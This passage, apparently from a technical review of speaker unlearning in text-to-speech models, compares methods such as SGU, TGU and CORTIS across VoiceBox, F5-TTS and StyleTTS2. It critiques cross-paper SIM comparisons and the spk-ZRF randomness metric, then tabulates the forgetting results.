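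The 2025 paper used HiFi-GAN as its vocoder, the program that turns spectrograms into sound, while the 2026 paper used DiffWave. This difference is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.107, since SIM fell by only 0.03 or 0.04 when Chen and colleagues passed real recordings through another vocoder, Vocos. A difference in learning rate is another possible explanation. The 2026 paper gives a rate of 0.00001 for SGU, but the 2025 paper gives no separate rate for it. Chance could also have contributed, since the training was not repeated in either paper.

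SGU's apparent tendency to do more harm with each additional forgotten speaker may not be real. In the 2025 results, its score for retained speakers fell from 0.586 with one forgotten speaker to 0.523 with ten, but that fall of 0.063 is smaller than the difference between the two papers' scores with one forgotten speaker. In both papers, SGU clearly harms retained speakers' scores more than TGU does.

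The two groups also disagree about whether SGU and TGU can handle speakers outside the training data. Lee and colleagues claim they can't, but in a 2025 test by Kim and colleagues, TGU lowered an unseen speaker's SIM from 0.678 to 0.186. Lee and colleagues tested only TruS and the original F5-TTS on unseen speakers, so their results don't support the claim.

The error may come from their description of SGU and TGU as retraining on data without the forgotten person's recordings, when both methods train on those recordings. Retraining without them would do nothing for somebody who was never in the data, and SGU could hardly have reached 0.106 in the rerun that way.

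### Why SIM scores don't transfer between papers

The verifier in the VoiceBox studies gives two strangers an average SIM of 0.09. The verifier that Lertpetchpun and colleagues used gives a stranger's voice about 0.63, and its default threshold for a match is 0.86. A SIM of 0.6 therefore means a good copy in the VoiceBox studies but a complete change of voice in the study by Lertpetchpun and colleagues.

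Both scales can reflect the same judgments about voices. Suppose a second verifier produces the same embeddings as the first, scaled to length 1, but adds one component with a value of √1.5 to every voice. Each embedding's squared length becomes 2.5, and a pair that scored s before now scores

(s + 1.5) / 2.5.

Suppose a second verifier scores strangers at 0.64 instead of 0.09, and a same-speaker pair at 0.86 instead of 0.66. If it ranks all pairs in the same order, it is just as good at telling people apart. But TGU's result on VoiceBox, a fall from 0.708 to 0.169, would become a fall from 0.88 to 0.67. The drop would be 24% instead of 76%, even though the audio is identical. Real verifiers differ in more complicated ways, but this example shows why raw scores and percentage drops are both unsafe to compare across verifiers.

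A fairer comparison uses the score of strangers as the zero point:

share removed = (SIM before − SIM after) / (SIM before − SIM of strangers).

In this example, the share is 87 percent with either verifier. Calculating it requires measuring strangers' voices with the same verifier on similar recordings, and Lee and colleagues don't provide that measurement for F5-TTS.

The choice of recordings affects scores as much as the choice of verifier. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the original F5-TTS scored 0.668 for LibriSpeech readers but 0.217 for people in CREMA-D, a collection of acted emotional speech. In the 2026 VoiceBox study, an average below 0.32 counts as successful forgetting, so by that rule F5-TTS would count as having forgotten the CREMA-D speakers without any unlearning. Scores also vary with the selection within LibriSpeech, where Chen and colleagues list 0.754, 0.69 and 0.68 for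 three sets of real recordings, partly from other papers.

The studies also define "retained speaker" differently. The VoiceBox and F5-TTS studies test people whose recordings were not used in the unlearning training. Lertpetchpun and colleagues test new clips from the people whose voices they used as training targets. Their retained speakers should therefore have an advantage, which makes the losses in StyleTTS2 more worrying.

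WER has a similar but smaller problem. Chen and colleagues transcribed the same F5-TTS outputs with two recognisers and got WERs of 2.42 and 2.09. TGU raised the WER on VoiceBox by 0.3 or 0.4, so a difference of that size between papers may come from the recogniser alone.

### The randomness score

A low SIM shows that the output voice differs from the prompt, but not that the substitute voice is unpredictable. Kim and colleagues introduced speaker-Zero Retrain Forgetting (spk-ZRF) to measure that unpredictability.

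1. Generate a sentence from a speaker's clip with the modified model.
2. Generate the same sentence with the original model from text alone, which gives a random voice.
3. Compute a speaker embedding for each output and convert both to probability distributions, P and Q, with the softmax function. If a is the first embedding, Pₖ = exp(aₖ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ).
4. Average the two distributions, M = (P + Q) / 2, and compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them: JSD = ½·KL(P ‖ M) + ½·KL(Q ‖ M), where KL(P ‖ M) = Σₖ Pₖ log(Pₖ / Mₖ).
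5. Average the divergence over all test sentences and subtract it from 1.

With base-2 logarithms, the divergence lies between 0 and 1, so the score does too. Kim and colleagues interpret a score near 1 to mean that the voices are almost as random as those the original model produces without a prompt, and a score near 0 to mean that the voices follow a regular pattern that someone could trace back to the speaker.

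The score compares each output with only one random voice and never compares the outputs with one another. In a simplified example with only two voices, A = (0.9, 0.1) and B = (0.1, 0.9), the original model chooses between them at random. The divergence is 0 between identical voices and 0.53 between A and B. A modified model that also chooses at random, independently, matches the original's choice half the time, so its average divergence is 0.27 and its score is 0.73. A model that always outputs the middle voice (0.5, 0.5) has a divergence of 0.15 every time, so it gets a higher score, 0.85, even though its output is completely predictable.

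The table compares four such models and adds a more direct measure, the average SIM between pairs of outputs. The SIM calculation uses the two numbers as an embedding, with half of the prompts assumed to be in each voice.

| Response to a forgotten speaker's clip | spk-ZRF | SIM, outputs from the same clip | SIM, outputs from different people's clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B at random | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
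| Always A | 0.73 | 1 | 1 |
| Always the middle voice | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |
| A copy of the prompt | 0.73 | 1 | 0.61 |

A model that copies every prompt perfectly gets the same spk-ZRF as one that responds at random, because the calculation never uses the prompt's voice. The last two columns distinguish these cases. If outputs from one clip resemble each other more than outputs from different people's clips do, the voice depends on the prompt. If all outputs resemble each other more than the original model's text-only outputs do, the voices vary too little.

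The published scores are consistent with this weakness. On the forgotten speakers, the original VoiceBox scored 0.846 although it copied all of them, and TGU scored 0.871. On retained speakers, fine-tuning without forgetting anyone lowered the score from 0.857 to 0.821, a larger change than TGU produced on forgotten speakers. On F5-TTS, the original model scored 0.925 and TGU 0.933. The score does drop when a model produces noise. KL maximisation, which made VoiceBox do this for forgotten speakers, had the lowest score, 0.810.

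The spk-ZRF scale also depends on the length of the verifier's embeddings, which is arbitrary. The embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a SIM of 0 and a spk-ZRF of 0.84. Multiplying both by 3 leaves SIM at 0 but lowers spk-ZRF to 0.28, because softmax exaggerates larger differences. This is one reason the higher scores on F5-TTS may not mean that its voices are more random.

The idea could partly work if both outputs started from the same noise. A perfectly trained TGU student should ignore a forgotten speaker's clip, so from the same noise it should produce nearly the same voice as the original model does from text alone. A high score would then mean that the clip had little influence. Kim and colleagues don't say whether they used the same noise. Measuring the spread of the outputs is simpler and works for methods with other kinds of target. Twenty outputs from each of ten forgotten speakers'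 clips would give 190 pairs per clip, and the team already had the software to compare them.

### The cases side by side

The percentages in the table below are shares of the removable similarity, calculated using a strangers' SIM of 0.09 for VoiceBox and 0.63 for StyleTTS2. The value for F5-TTS is unknown, so the calculation uses 0.10, an assumption based on SGU's score of 0.106. "In turn" means one request after another, with SIM averaged over the three forgotten speakers after the last request. Only the 2025 VoiceBox study tested similar voices separately.

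| Model and method | Target voice | Number forgotten | Forgotten speakers' SIM | Retained speakers' SIM | Similar voices tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoiceBox, SGU | Retained speaker's recording | 10 seen | 0.708 → 0.194 (83%) | 0.649 → 0.523 (23%) | Yes: greater loss |
| VoiceBox, TGU | Random generated voice | 10 seen | 0.708 → 0.169 (87%) | 0.649 → 0.631 (3%) | Yes: no extra loss |
| VoiceBox trained on LibriTTS, TGU | Random generated voice | 10 seen | 0.503 → 0.184 (77%) | 0.610 → 0.548 (12%) | No |
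| VoiceBox, TGU | Random generated voice | 1 unseen | 0.678 → 0.186 (84%) | 0.649 → 0.630 (3%) | No |
| VoiceBox, TGU | Random generated voice | 3 seen, in turn | 0.754 → 0.443 (47%) | 0.649 → 0.582 (12%) | No |
| VoiceBox, CORTIS | Random generated voice | 3 seen, in turn | 0.754 → 0.148 (91%) | 0.649 → 0.557 (16%) | No |
| F5-TTS, SGU | Retained speaker's recording | 10 seen | 0.657 → 0.106 (99%) | 0.678 → 0.290 (67%) | No |
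| F5-TTS, TGU | Random generated voice | 10 seen | 0.657 → 0.510 (26%) | 0.678 → 0.549 (22%) | No |
| StyleTTS2, TGP | Retained speaker, generated style vector | 15 seen | 0.88 → 0.72 (64%) | 0.87 → 0.81 (25%) | No |
| StyleTTS2, TGP | Retained speaker, generated style vector | 100 seen | 0.88 → 0.78 (40%) | 0.87 → 0.79 (33%) | No |
| StyleTTS2, EGP | Retained speaker, style vector from a recording | 15 seen | 0.88 → 0.74 (56%) | 0.87 → 0.87 (0%) | No |
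| StyleTTS2, EGP | Retained speaker, style vector from a recording | 100 seen | 0.88 → 0.81 (28%) | 0.87 → 0.83 (17%) | No |
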